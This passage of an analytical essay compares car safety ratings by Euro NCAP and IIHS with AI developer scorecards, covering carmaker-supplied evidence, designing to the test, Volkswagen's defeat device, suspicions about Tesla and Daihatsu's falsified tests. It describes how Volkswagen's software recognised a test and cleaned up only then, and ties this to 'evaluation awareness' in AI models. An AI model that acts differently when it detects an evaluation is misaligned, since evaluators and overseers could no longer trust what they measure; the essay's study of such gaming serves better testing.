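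IIHS's assessment is narrower and treats some failures, such as not monitoring the driver at all, as decisive. Euro NCAP has no seat belt test in this protocol and gives only bonus points for locking out a driver who is repeatedly distracted. IIHS doesn't assess whether the car can follow a bend, what happens when dirt covers the radar, or whether the brochure is accurate. An IIHS grade measures how hard the system is to misuse, while a Euro NCAP grade also reflects how good the system is, which is harder to express in one word.

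### What Euro NCAP checks and what it accepts

Carmakers supply a lot of the evidence for their own grades. The table draws on the three protocols, including Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), which sets out the cruise control, steering and speed limit tests.

| Subject | What the carmaker supplies | What Euro NCAP or its laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Name, marketing, handbook | The published material | Reads it |
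| Response to the driver's steering | Nothing | Measures it on a track |
| Keeping in lane through an S-bend | Notice if the car would slow down only on a mapped road | Drives it at four speeds from 60 to 130 km/h |
| Braking for stopped or slower vehicles | Predicted result at every speed | Tests a sample of speeds |
| Vehicles cutting in or out | Predicted results | Tests every speed |
| Distraction, sleep | A dossier, with a predicted score for distraction | Reviews the dossier and spot-checks some cases |
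| Blocked sensors | A questionnaire on the expected effects | Covers each sensor in turn |
| Speed limits that depend on rain, time and so on | A dossier with its own road or simulation data | Reviews the dossier |
| Warnings of hazards ahead | Self-declaration forms | Accepts the forms |
| Assisted lane changes | A car with the feature | Gives points for having it |

The predictions are colour-coded. For cruise control, green means that the car will avoid hitting another vehicle, orange means that it will slow by more than 15 km/h before emergency braking, and grey means that it will slow by 15 km/h or less. For the approach to a stopped car on a straight road, the laboratory could test eight speeds from 60 to 130 km/h, but it normally tests three: the highest speed marked green, the highest marked orange, and one chosen at random. If a prediction is wrong, the laboratory tests neighbouring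 speeds until the results match the predictions.

Testing only the highest speed claimed and one random speed is a clever way to save money. Stopping gets harder as speed rises, so a car that avoids a collision at 110 km/h will usually avoid one at 80, which makes the highest speed claimed the best single check. That check works less well for odd failures, such as software that misreads the target at one particular speed. If the random test picks from the six remaining speeds, it has a one in six chance of finding such a failure. The carmaker also has little reason to predict cautiously, because it seems to lose only points that its car didn't deserve when a prediction is wrong. Euro NCAP could discourage optimistic predictions by testing every speed once one prediction fails, as it already does when a carmaker supplies no predictions.

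The dossiers require more trust in the carmaker. For driver monitoring, the carmaker must show that the system works for drivers from their teens to the age of 80, for every skin tone, in light from full sun to near darkness, and despite beards, face masks and clear glasses. The system is allowed to fail when the driver wears dark sunglasses or a hat, as long as it informs the driver within ten seconds. Euro NCAP therefore covers far more everyday driving conditions than IIHS does, but it relies mostly on the carmaker's evidence, and a laboratory checks several cases before the points are awarded.

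For some speed limits, a carmaker may also submit results from a test bench, where the car's real electronics respond to a simulated road. Simulation is useful for testing rare conditions, such as a speed limit for snow in a country where it seldom snows, but a carmaker could leave the hardest cases out of its own simulation.

Outsiders can't check what carmakers submit in their dossiers, because Euro NCAP treats all of it as strictly confidential. An AI developer's system card is more open, since anyone can read and criticise it. But Euro NCAP can test the car itself, so a carmaker that invents a result risks having a laboratory repeat the test, and it doesn't know which results the laboratory will check.

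### Choosing and preparing the car

Each of Euro NCAP's member organisations pays for at least one car a year, usually a model that matters in its own country, and carmakers nominate and pay for others. If a member pays and the carmaker doesn't supply the required data, the car scores zero for the part of the assessment that needs the data. If the carmaker pays, testing can't start until the data arrive. Unlike an AI developer that ignores FLI's survey, a carmaker knows in advance what will happen if it doesn't supply the data.

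When a model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys the cars anonymously from dealers, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. Once the cars reach the laboratory, Euro NCAP sends the carmaker their identification numbers and asks it to confirm their specification. For new models, it may pick cars at the factory or at random from production. The assisted driving test uses a car with all the relevant options, even those that customers can get only by subscription.

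Euro NCAP has a rule against cars built specially for its tests. If the laboratory finds a part with a prototype or sample label, Euro NCAP orders a retest. It then selects the test cars for the carmaker's next two models by stricter methods, such as from dealers' stock, at least a month after customer deliveries begin. Euro NCAP has less protection against software made specially for the tests. The car must have the latest version, and the laboratory compares the version number on the car's screen with the one the carmaker declared. This check would catch an old version, but not a current version that behaves differently on a test track.

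Euro NCAP encourages carmakers to check the test set-up and ask laboratory staff for changes, but they may not change anything that affects the test themselves. Anyone who interferes gets a warning, then has to leave the site, and may be banned from later tests. Carmakers may also advise on where to place the material that blocks a sensor. Their help prevents unfair failures, such as when the laboratory covers the wrong piece of plastic, but it also lets them know when and where the test will happen.

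For systems that work only on mapped roads, Euro NCAP's protocol recommends that the carmaker set up the test car to treat the laboratory's track as a motorway. The laboratory can then test for itself how the system handles an unresponsive driver, whereas IIHS may have to rely on the manufacturer's verification. The disadvantage is that the test car differs from the cars on sale, and its software contains the location of the test track. I think this is still better than accepting a carmaker's word, provided the laboratory checks that nothing else in the car has changed.

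### From the track to the road

Many cars show the speed limit on the dashboard, using a camera that reads signs, a digital map, or both, and some adjust their cruise control to match. Since January 2026 Euro NCAP has checked the accuracy of this information on public roads. The European Transport Safety Council's news item *Euro NCAP* (2026) described this as the first independent verification of speed limit information outside a test track.

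The drive covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least a tenth of it after dark. At least 60 per cent is on motorways, 20 to 30 per cent on roads between towns, and 5 to 10 per cent in towns. Euro NCAP calculates two figures:

- distance accuracy = distance driven with the correct limit displayed ÷ total distance
- event accuracy = events handled correctly ÷ total events

An event is usually a change in either the real speed limit or the displayed one, so suddenly displaying a limit that doesn't exist counts as an error. The display normally has to update within two seconds of a change in the real limit to count as correct.

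Distance accuracy and event accuracy are worth 2 points each, and the threshold is 80 per cent, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points for events. The two measures are useful together because motorways have few signs and long distances. A car that showed the right limit for 90 km of motorway and got every sign wrong over 10 km of villages would have a distance accuracy of 90 per cent but a very low event accuracy. However, event accuracy covers only the kinds of limit that the carmaker claims its system can handle. A carmaker could therefore improve it by leaving out a kind of sign that its cameras often misread, though it would give up the separate points for that feature.

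The road check suggests that Euro NCAP doesn't consider a track good enough for testing whether a car shows the right speed limit. Testers can put up a clean sign on a track and see whether the camera reads it, but they can't reproduce the faded signs and temporary roadworks of several countries, or find out where the car's maps are out of date. The road standard is quite lenient, since a car can earn the 2 points for distance while showing the wrong limit for almost 400 of the 2,000 km.

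On public roads, Euro NCAP can drive a car past hundreds of speed signs, but it can't put a stopped vehicle on a motorway to see whether the car will hit it, so the collision tests have to stay on the track. The protocol doesn't require Euro NCAP to keep the road route secret or change it. If Euro NCAP used the same roads every time, a carmaker could correct its maps along that route and neglect the rest.

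The road check also has very little weight in assisted driving grades. Its 4 points are part of the vehicle assistance score, which affects the grade only when it is lower than the driver engagement score. With its 2025 scores, Autopilot could have lost all 4 points and kept the same grade.

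## The small overlap crash test and what car makers did about it

IIHS has found that drivers of cars that did well in some of its older crash tests are less likely to die when they crash, but it has no evidence that better safeguard ratings save lives. After IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, carmakers redesigned dozens of models to do well in it, and some strengthened only the one side that IIHS was crashing.

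### Crashing a quarter of the front

In the test, a car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) strikes with only the driver's-side quarter of its front against a rigid barrier five feet tall. This imitates a crash in which the corner of a car hits a tree, a utility pole or another vehicle. IIHS grades the car on intrusion (how far the crash pushes the structure into the cabin), sensor readings from a seat-belted dummy, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement.

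IIHS had run an easier version of the test since 1995, in which 40 per cent of a car's front overlaps the barrier. By 2012 virtually every model did well in it, but people were still dying in those cars. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers were small overlap crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In a small overlap crash, the barrier often misses the frame rails, the strong lengthwise beams that absorb much of the energy in other frontal crashes, so the cabin takes more of the impact.

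The first results covered 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned a good rating, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable (Claims Journal, 2012). Four cars were marginal and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. Across all vehicles rated early in the programme, about 10 per cent earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one.

### The redesigns

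Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating.

*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after their redesigns. Every carmaker had reinforced the cabin. About a third of the redesigns added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways so that it glances off. Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 cm, with the largest reductions in the models with the most changes.

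These changes had side effects. A car with a heavily reinforced cabin decelerates harder, and one that glances off the barrier throws its driver towards the door. In three cases the carmaker hadn't adapted the belts and airbags well enough, and the risk of injury went up. If IIHS had graded only intrusion, it would have counted all three as improvements.

### The passenger's side

IIHS engineers noticed cars with extra structure on the driver's side only. In 2016 they took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on that side too.

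| SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) | Difference on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Similar structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
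| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 25 cm more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 33 cm more intrusion, and the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side alone, which a visual inspection would have missed.

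Some asymmetry is unavoidable because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. But neither explanation accounts for the 33 cm difference in the RAV4.

IIHS also ran the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, was not surprised. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, raters run that test on the right side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left. The RAV4 did well on both sides in the 40 per cent test but poorly on the right in the small overlap test, which is strong evidence that the tests shaped the car.

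Ford did something similar with the 2015 F-150. The crew cab earned good ratings in every crash test and a Top Safety Pick award, but the extended cab was only marginal in the small overlap test, IIHS reported. Ford had welded bars called wheel blockers to the crew cab's frame to push the front wheels away from the cabin in a crash, but had left them off the extended cab. IIHS tested the extended cab only after the trade paper Automotive News pointed out the missing bars, according to *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test*. David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, said that this "shortchanges buyers" who assume the two cabs offer the same protection. Ford replied that it had started with the version that made up 83 per cent of sales, Autoblog (2015) reported. Ford added the bars to the extended cab for 2016, which then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *2018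 Ford F-150*.

### Why this wasn't cheating

These carmakers were designing to the test, which means improving a product only in the conditions that the test covers. This differs from deliberate cheating because the car IIHS tested was the same as the car customers could buy, and it did protect its driver better.

IIHS had even encouraged driver-side fixes as a temporary measure. Its spokesman, Russ Rader, defended them to Mays in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, arguing that a full redesign may be years away and that every car that crashes has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. This is a good argument for a temporary fix, because a carmaker with limited engineering time can protect more people by fixing the driver's side of two models than both sides of one, but it doesn't support leaving the passenger's side weak indefinitely. More than 1,600 front-seat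 passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014.

A good rating could mislead buyers who took it to cover both front seats, as most families probably would have. The RAV4's rating was accurate for the driver but wrong for the front passenger.

Mays asked every major carmaker about the problem, but their answers would not have shown which cars had it. Honda said that it gave both sides the same protection, which the CR-V's result roughly supports. Hyundai said that its designs might differ from side to side but should protect both occupants equally, and the Tucson's result supports this. Toyota called the information proprietary. GM, Nissan and Ford didn't reply, so a reader could not have learned from them that GM's Buick Encore had a similar structure on both sides and Nissan's Rogue did not.

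### Testing both sides, or choosing one at random

IIHS corrected the problem by adding a passenger-side test in October 2017, and from 2018 it required a good or acceptable result for the Top Safety Pick+ award. In the first group tested, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure, and the main weakness was now the airbags. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating the next spring. IIHS had said in 2016 that it might add such a test, and Mueller thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention.

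A second crash test means destroying a second car for every model, so IIHS let manufacturers run the passenger-side test themselves on cars they expected to rate acceptable or better. It planned occasional audit tests. This saved money, but the first published ratings probably made the market look better than it was, since a company would be unlikely to submit a car that had done badly.

IIHS already had a cheaper remedy in its roof-strength test, in which a machine presses a metal plate against one side of the roof. For most cars, IIHS picked the side at random. If the roof looked asymmetrical, engineers chose the side they expected to be weaker, according to IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022). Each model still needed only one test, but a carmaker had to strengthen both sides because it couldn't know which one IIHS would choose. If a carmaker secretly strengthened only one side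 of the roof on each of five models, IIHS would have a 3 per cent chance of choosing the strong side every time.

Rader told Mays that IIHS was considering the same random choice of side for the small overlap test. IIHS didn't adopt it, and there are reasonable arguments against it. Two cars with the same one-sided structure could get opposite ratings by luck. A passenger also has a bigger airbag and no steering wheel, so a driver-side result for one car isn't fully comparable with a passenger-side result for another. Random choice deters one-sided designs well, but testing both sides gives buyers more information about a particular car. In 2024 IIHS combined the two small overlap tests into a single rating (IIHS, 2026).

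### Did fewer drivers die?

A car that does well against a barrier might still do badly against a tree or a truck. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, investigated this using American crash records from 2012 to 2020. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes. They used logistic regression, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors, to adjust for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

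Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 per cent for acceptable vehicles and 5 per cent for marginal ones, though the last difference could be due to chance. Improving from marginal to acceptable therefore seems to matter more than improving from acceptable to good, which adds only one percentage point to the reduction.

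The 12 per cent effect covers all frontal crashes, because the records don't identify small overlap ones, so it may seem small for such extensive redesigns. If small overlap crashes cause about a quarter of frontal deaths, and the redesigns helped only in those crashes, the risk of dying in them must have fallen by almost half. This estimate is rough, because the figure of a quarter comes from a study that counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

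The change in the death rate is stronger evidence than any test score. IIHS tests cars at one speed, with one barrier and one size of dummy, and carmakers know all three in advance. The crash records cover drivers of all sizes hitting many different things. If carmakers had built structures that worked only against the IIHS barrier, their ratings would have improved just as much, but the death rate would hardly have changed.

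One weakness of the study is that IIHS was evaluating its own test. Another is that people who buy better-rated cars may differ from other buyers in ways that the adjustments miss. Teoh and Monfort don't list seat belt use among the factors they adjusted for, and in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) found that people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less often. Some of the 12 per cent could therefore be due to belt use.

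Across all types of crash, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 6 per cent less likely to die, according to Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. If about half of driver deaths happen in frontal crashes, a 12 per cent reduction in those deaths alone would produce the whole 6 per cent. This also makes a purely behavioural explanation less likely, because more careful or more consistently belted drivers should have been safer in other crashes too.

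The study counts only drivers, so it can't show whether carmakers improved the passenger's side or whether passengers benefited. Schumacher and her co-authors examined the passenger-side test, using deaths per registered vehicle. Among people wearing belts, the death rate was only 3 per cent lower in vehicles with a good passenger-side rating than in the rest, compared with 20 per cent for the driver-side test. They estimate that improvements on the passenger-side test have saved 185 lives so far, and those on the driver-side test about 3,600.

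These figures don't adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight, and they assume that the share of good-rated cars would not have risen without the tests. The passenger-side test is newer, and the front passenger seat is often empty. The correction fixed the difference between the two sides of the car, but there is little evidence yet of how many people it has saved.

### Why the evidence took a decade

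Deaths are rare for any one model, so researchers need a very large number of cars to compare death rates. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) reports an average of 37 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years for 2023 models (a registered vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year). To have a good chance of detecting a 12 per cent difference in death rates between two groups of cars, researchers would need roughly a thousand deaths in each group. At the average rate, a model with 200,000 cars on the road would take about 135 years to reach that number.

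Researchers therefore have to pool many models with the same rating, which works because crash ratings apply to large numbers of nearly identical cars. When IIHS calculates death rates for a single model, it includes data from up to three earlier model years if the design hasn't changed much. It covers only models with at least 100,000 vehicle years or 20 deaths. A model with just 100,000 vehicle years would have about four deaths at the average rate, so one or two crashes could change its ranking considerably.

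Even pooled data can leave a lot of uncertainty. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), C. M. Farmer's study of the older 40 per cent overlap test, looked at head-on crashes between a good-rated and a poor-rated vehicle of the same type. The odds of dying were 74 per cent lower for the driver of the good-rated vehicle, but the uncertainty range was 28 to 91 per cent.

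Most of the cars in such results are old by the time the results are published. Teoh and Monfort published theirs 11 years after the first small overlap ratings, when almost every new car was already rated good. Their result was too late to help buyers choose between those cars, but it gave IIHS a reason to trust the test.

### A faster response to a newer test

Carmakers seem to have responded even faster to a newer test of automatic emergency braking, which IIHS calls front crash prevention. In April 2024, only one of the first 10 small SUVs tested was rated good, and two more were rated acceptable (IIHS, 2024). By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested were rated good or acceptable (IIHS, *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, 2025).

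The rise from 30 to 73 per cent in ten months isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the two groups of vehicles aren't comparable. The first contained only small SUVs, while the second also included luxury models from BMW, Genesis and Cadillac, which may have better sensors. Also, 14 of the 22 successful ratings apply to vehicles from the 2024 model year or earlier. Many of these were probably on sale before IIHS published its first results, so their makers can't have been reacting to those results, though they may have known that a harder test was coming. It would be fairer to retest the SUVs that failed in April 2024 after their makers had updated them.

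Later figures suggest that the improvement wasn't just due to a lucky choice of cars. IIHS reported that more than 70 per cent of the 85 model-year 2025 vehicles it evaluated were good or acceptable, as were over 77 per cent of the 2026 models it had tested by March 2026. The 2025 group is large, and the test did not yet count towards an award when those cars came out.

The test is also harder to satisfy with a narrow fix than the one it replaced. The old version ran at 12 and 25 mph with a car-shaped target in the middle of the lane, and by the end of 2022 every vehicle IIHS tested was earning the top rating. The new one runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph, adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer, and places the car and motorcycle targets off to one side in some trials.

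Motorcycles were the most common problem. All seven poor-rated vehicles in the February 2025 group hit the motorcycle target at 31 mph, and even those rated acceptable hit it at 43 mph. The old ratings had not revealed this because IIHS had never tested with a motorcycle target. Some carmakers had probably tuned their brakes for the target IIHS had been using, much as Toyota had strengthened the side of the RAV4 that IIHS crashed.

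A car that now stops for a motorcycle at 43 mph on a test track has almost certainly improved, but nobody has yet shown how many crashes this prevents. Insurance claims could help researchers estimate that number much sooner than data on deaths allowed for the small overlap test, because rear-end crashes are far more common than fatal ones. IIHS doesn't penalise false alarms in this test or in its safeguard tests.

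## Recognising the test and falsifying the data

Toyota designed the RAV4 to the small overlap test, but some carmakers have gone further and cheated. If software controls what a test measures, a car can detect the test and behave better until it ends. This is test recognition. AI researchers call the detection part evaluation awareness when a model does it. A carmaker that runs its own official tests can falsify the results without such software. Volkswagen has admitted to test recognition and Daihatsu to falsifying tests. In 2022 some people suspected Tesla of test recognition too, but nobody has shown that its cars did this.

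### How Volkswagen's cars told a test from a drive

Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test, not a safety rating. American regulators measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and a carmaker can't sell a model without their certificate. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, were about to take effect. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, its supervisors realised they couldn't design an engine that met the limits and attracted enough American buyers, so they had engineers give the car two modes. The car met the limits in "dyno" mode but sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount in "street" mode.

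Running cleanly all the time would have had drawbacks. Volkswagen's larger engines would have used more of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the cars would have needed a bigger tank and had a smaller boot. Contag, Li and colleagues note in *How They Did It* that New York's attorney general alleged the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, instead of the required 120,000.

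Contag and colleagues studied engine software and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online, and worked out how the cars recognised a test. The standard American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km, always at the same published speeds, so a car on that test has covered a known distance at every moment. Volkswagen's software tracked time and distance and compared them with stored upper and lower limits for several official tests. Once the car was outside the limits for all of them, the software switched to street mode. For example, a driver who covered 15 km of motorway in the first ten minutes would be far ahead of the city test, which averages 34 km/h.

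At first the software assumed that a test was under way until it could rule one out. This was the safer default for cheating, because a car that switched to street mode in the laboratory would fail the test, while one that stayed in dyno mode on the road would only run cleanly for a while. Around 2012, parts began to break on customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in dyno mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system.

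Volkswagen responded by improving the cheat. Cars now started in street mode and switched when they detected a test. They also monitored the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn it on a dynamometer. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out some of the stored tests. Volkswagen added the steering check to existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

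Several engineers had objected to the software as early as 2006. The supervisor who heard their concerns decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

### What exposed Volkswagen

Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed again. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In the official city test at the California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The report did not name the makers, but the university later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens (WVU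 Today, 2015).

These measurements revealed a large discrepancy but did not prove that anyone had cheated, because road emissions depend on driving conditions. The third car stayed within the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly one, and the second car met the limit on flat stretches of a long motorway drive at a steady 120 km/h. When California's regulator asked for an explanation, Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty by blaming driving patterns and technical problems.

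The regulator asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests, and both it and its federal counterpart threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted to the software on 3 September, almost 18 months after some of its staff had learned of the road results. By then it had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States.

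The power to withhold approval was probably as important as the road measurements. Euro NCAP or IIHS could publish a similar discrepancy and refuse to rate the car, but neither could keep it off the market until its maker explained. Even the regulators sometimes relied too much on the company's word. In March 2015 staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told the California regulator that their larger engines did not have the same problem. The regulator approved those engines the next day, and Audi admitted eight months later that they had a defeat device too. (A defeat device is the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason.)

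Reading the software is another way to find a defeat device. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for Volkswagen's time and distance checks, and found them in 406 of more than 900 engine software files. In 333 of these, at least one check was active. The search took less than two minutes per file on average, far quicker than putting every car on a dynamometer. But the researchers already knew what kind of check to look for, and their program wasn't designed to find the simpler, timer-based device they identified by hand in the Fiat 500X.

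A laboratory can also look for hidden modes by changing the test. If inspectors had driven a Volkswagen on the same dynamometer at speeds that matched no official test, its emissions should have jumped. Federal regulators told carmakers in September 2015 that they were adding evaluations to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. A rater that changes the test gives up some fairness, because published, identical conditions make two cars' results comparable. It could keep the standard test for the score and use an unannounced variation only to check that the car behaves consistently.

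### The test bodies' names in Tesla's software

In September 2022 a Twitter user called Green, known for finding unannounced features in Tesla's software, noticed that Tesla had added the name of ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, to software that already contained the names of Euro NCAP, its Korean counterpart and a Chinese testing ground. Green asked why, and wrote that Tesla gave testing organisations one-off versions of its software with their names in the title, "(with tweaked settings?)". Tesla could already switch features off by location, as it did with Full Self-Driving Beta in central Vancouver. It had also just announced that its Model Y had the highest overall score under Euro NCAP's newest protocol. CarExpert (2022) reported the suspicion that followed, and that Green couldn't confirm whether the names changed anything the car did. Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Didn't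 Likely Use Codes, GPS To Cheat Crash Tests*, pointed out that Green may have been asking a question rather than making an accusation.

Green's question mattered mainly for the parts of the rating that depend on software, such as automatic braking and lane keeping, because software could make a car brake more readily at a test track but couldn't stiffen its frame. On the road, braking more readily might annoy drivers with false alarms, so a dishonest carmaker would have a reason to do it only during the test. Nobody has found a test-only setting of this kind in a Tesla.

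Euro NCAP investigated, and its programme director, Aled Williams, said it had found no evidence of an attempt to cheat. Williams had been told that the names only identified the region for which a car was configured. For example, a car sold in Europe has to recognise European traffic signs, and Tesla added ANCAP's name when it began to sell the Model Y in Australasia. All production cars had the same code, so the names were not unique to the test cars.

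This explanation is plausible, but Green was not convinced. Japan has its own signs and road markings, and Green told McFarland in *A tweet launched an investigation into Tesla’s Autopilot software* that Japan's absence from the list was strange. Williams declined to comment on this, and Tesla did not respond to McFarland's request. The omission slightly weakens the explanation, although Tesla might have stored its Japanese settings under another name. The omission is not evidence that any car performed better on a test track.

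The statement that every car had the same code would, if true, rule out special software for test cars, but not software that recognises a test. Volkswagen put its defeat device in the cars it sold as well. Test recognition works best when the test car is identical to every other car, because an inspector who compares them will find no difference.

Euro NCAP had examined the software updates that Tesla supplied to test cars and found nothing wrong, but according to CarExpert it had not been able to verify the contents of the code. It relied on Tesla's word for the meaning of the names and, more importantly, for whether the cars identified test tracks. Williams said that a car could use GPS to do this, that Euro NCAP had put this to Tesla, and that "they absolutely deny that this is done". Euro NCAP had no evidence against the denial, but no independent proof of it either.

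When Williams said this in October 2022, Euro NCAP still planned to check that it could reproduce its official results. Repeating the tests at the same track would have been a weak check, because a car that recognised the location would do well again. A better check would have been to buy an ordinary Model Y, run the same tests at a site that no carmaker associates with testing, and compare the results. CarExpert offered to supply ANCAP with a car for such a test at a random location. If the car did equally well there, it would be hard to keep suspecting GPS, although a car could in theory recognise the test equipment instead.

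Tesla may also have adjusted the settings for each region to suit the local rating programme, and then used them in every car it sold there. CarExpert's account of Williams's explanation suggests something like this, since it links the code to what a car needs in each region to earn its advertised rating. That would be designing to the test, and the region's customers would get the same settings as the rater. Finding a test track's location in a car's software would prove even less today than it did in 2022, because Euro NCAP now recommends that carmakers set up some test cars to treat the track as a motorway.

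### Daihatsu's altered cars and false reports

Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota that makes small cars, ran many of the tests itself, so it did not need software that could recognise a test. Before a carmaker can mass-produce a model in Japan, it needs type approval from the transport ministry, which relies partly on the carmaker's own test reports. In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted to irregularities in its side-collision tests. It then commissioned an inquiry led by a former judge, according to The Sun Daily.

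On 20 December, Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that the inquiry had found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test. They affected three engines and 64 models, including 22 that Toyota sold under its own name. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest irregularity dated from 1989 and that they became more frequent from 2014. Toyota had been selling more models made by other companies since 2013, and acknowledged that developing them might have overburdened Daihatsu.

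MLIT's corrective order, *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024), describes how Daihatsu altered test cars, put false entries in test reports and manipulated data. The company also presented altered cars to the official inspection body, so even an inspector who watched the test might have recorded an accurate result for the wrong car.

The worst cases involved airbags. In a real crash, sensors must detect the impact and trigger the airbag at the right moment. Daihatsu rigged the airbags of three truck models to fire on a timer during crash tests. Such a test may show how well an airbag cushions the driver, but not whether the sensors would have triggered it. A carmaker can have innocent reasons to use a timer during development, such as when the sensors aren't ready, but the result isn't valid evidence that the finished car meets the standard. Toyota later disclosed that it had used development tests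 with timed airbags to certify two older models, the Crown and the Isis.

Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, in Japan and abroad. In January 2024 the ministry revoked type approval for the three trucks, the Daihatsu Gran Max and its Toyota and Mazda versions (Jiji Press, *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種*, 2024). It was the third such revocation in Japan, after others in 2022 and 2023. The ministry also gave Daihatsu a month to produce a plan to prevent further violations and ordered it to report on its progress every quarter. That same month, the ministry let shipments of five other models resume after finding that they met the standards (Roberts, *Daihatsu allowed to resume shipments of five models*, 2024).

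Most of the cars seem to have been acceptable. Daihatsu reported 142 violations in models for the Japanese market and said it had confirmed that the cars met the standards in 141 cases, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023). The exception was a small car whose doors might not unlock properly after a side collision. The testing company TÜV Rheinland Japan reviewed the checks, and Toyota knew of no related accidents.

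The ministry's own checks found 156 violations, 14 more than Daihatsu had reported, in the same number of models. Automotive World reported that further checks, including tests by the ministry, showed that the trucks did not meet the standards. In July 2024 Daihatsu recalled 22,616 of them, some in use since 2020, because the battery could come loose in a rear-end collision. MLIT's *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2024) attributed the defect to insufficient validation during development.

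Regular audits of finished cars might have caught the faulty trucks, but they would probably have missed most of the fraud. A car that meets the standard will pass an auditor's crash test whether or not the original report was honest. To find a false report, someone has to compare it with the raw data and the test car, or hear about it from the people who ran the test. This is a good argument for the Future of Life Institute's many survey questions about whistleblowing.

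Daihatsu's methods would not work when IIHS tests a car it has bought from a dealer, but they could work where a rater accepts a manufacturer's evidence, as IIHS did for some passenger-side crash tests and Euro NCAP does for driver monitoring. Both raters may repeat some of these tests, but a spot check would be unlikely to reveal that a carmaker had skipped a test if the car performs well.

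## Testing and inspecting AI developers directly

Anyone can send questions to a released AI model, so a rater can test one without the developer's help, much as IIHS tests a car it has bought from a dealer. Such graded tests exist but cover only part of what the AI scorecards try to judge. In 2026 a few evaluators also began to inspect developers from the inside, reading records that customers don't see.

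### A graded test of chatbots

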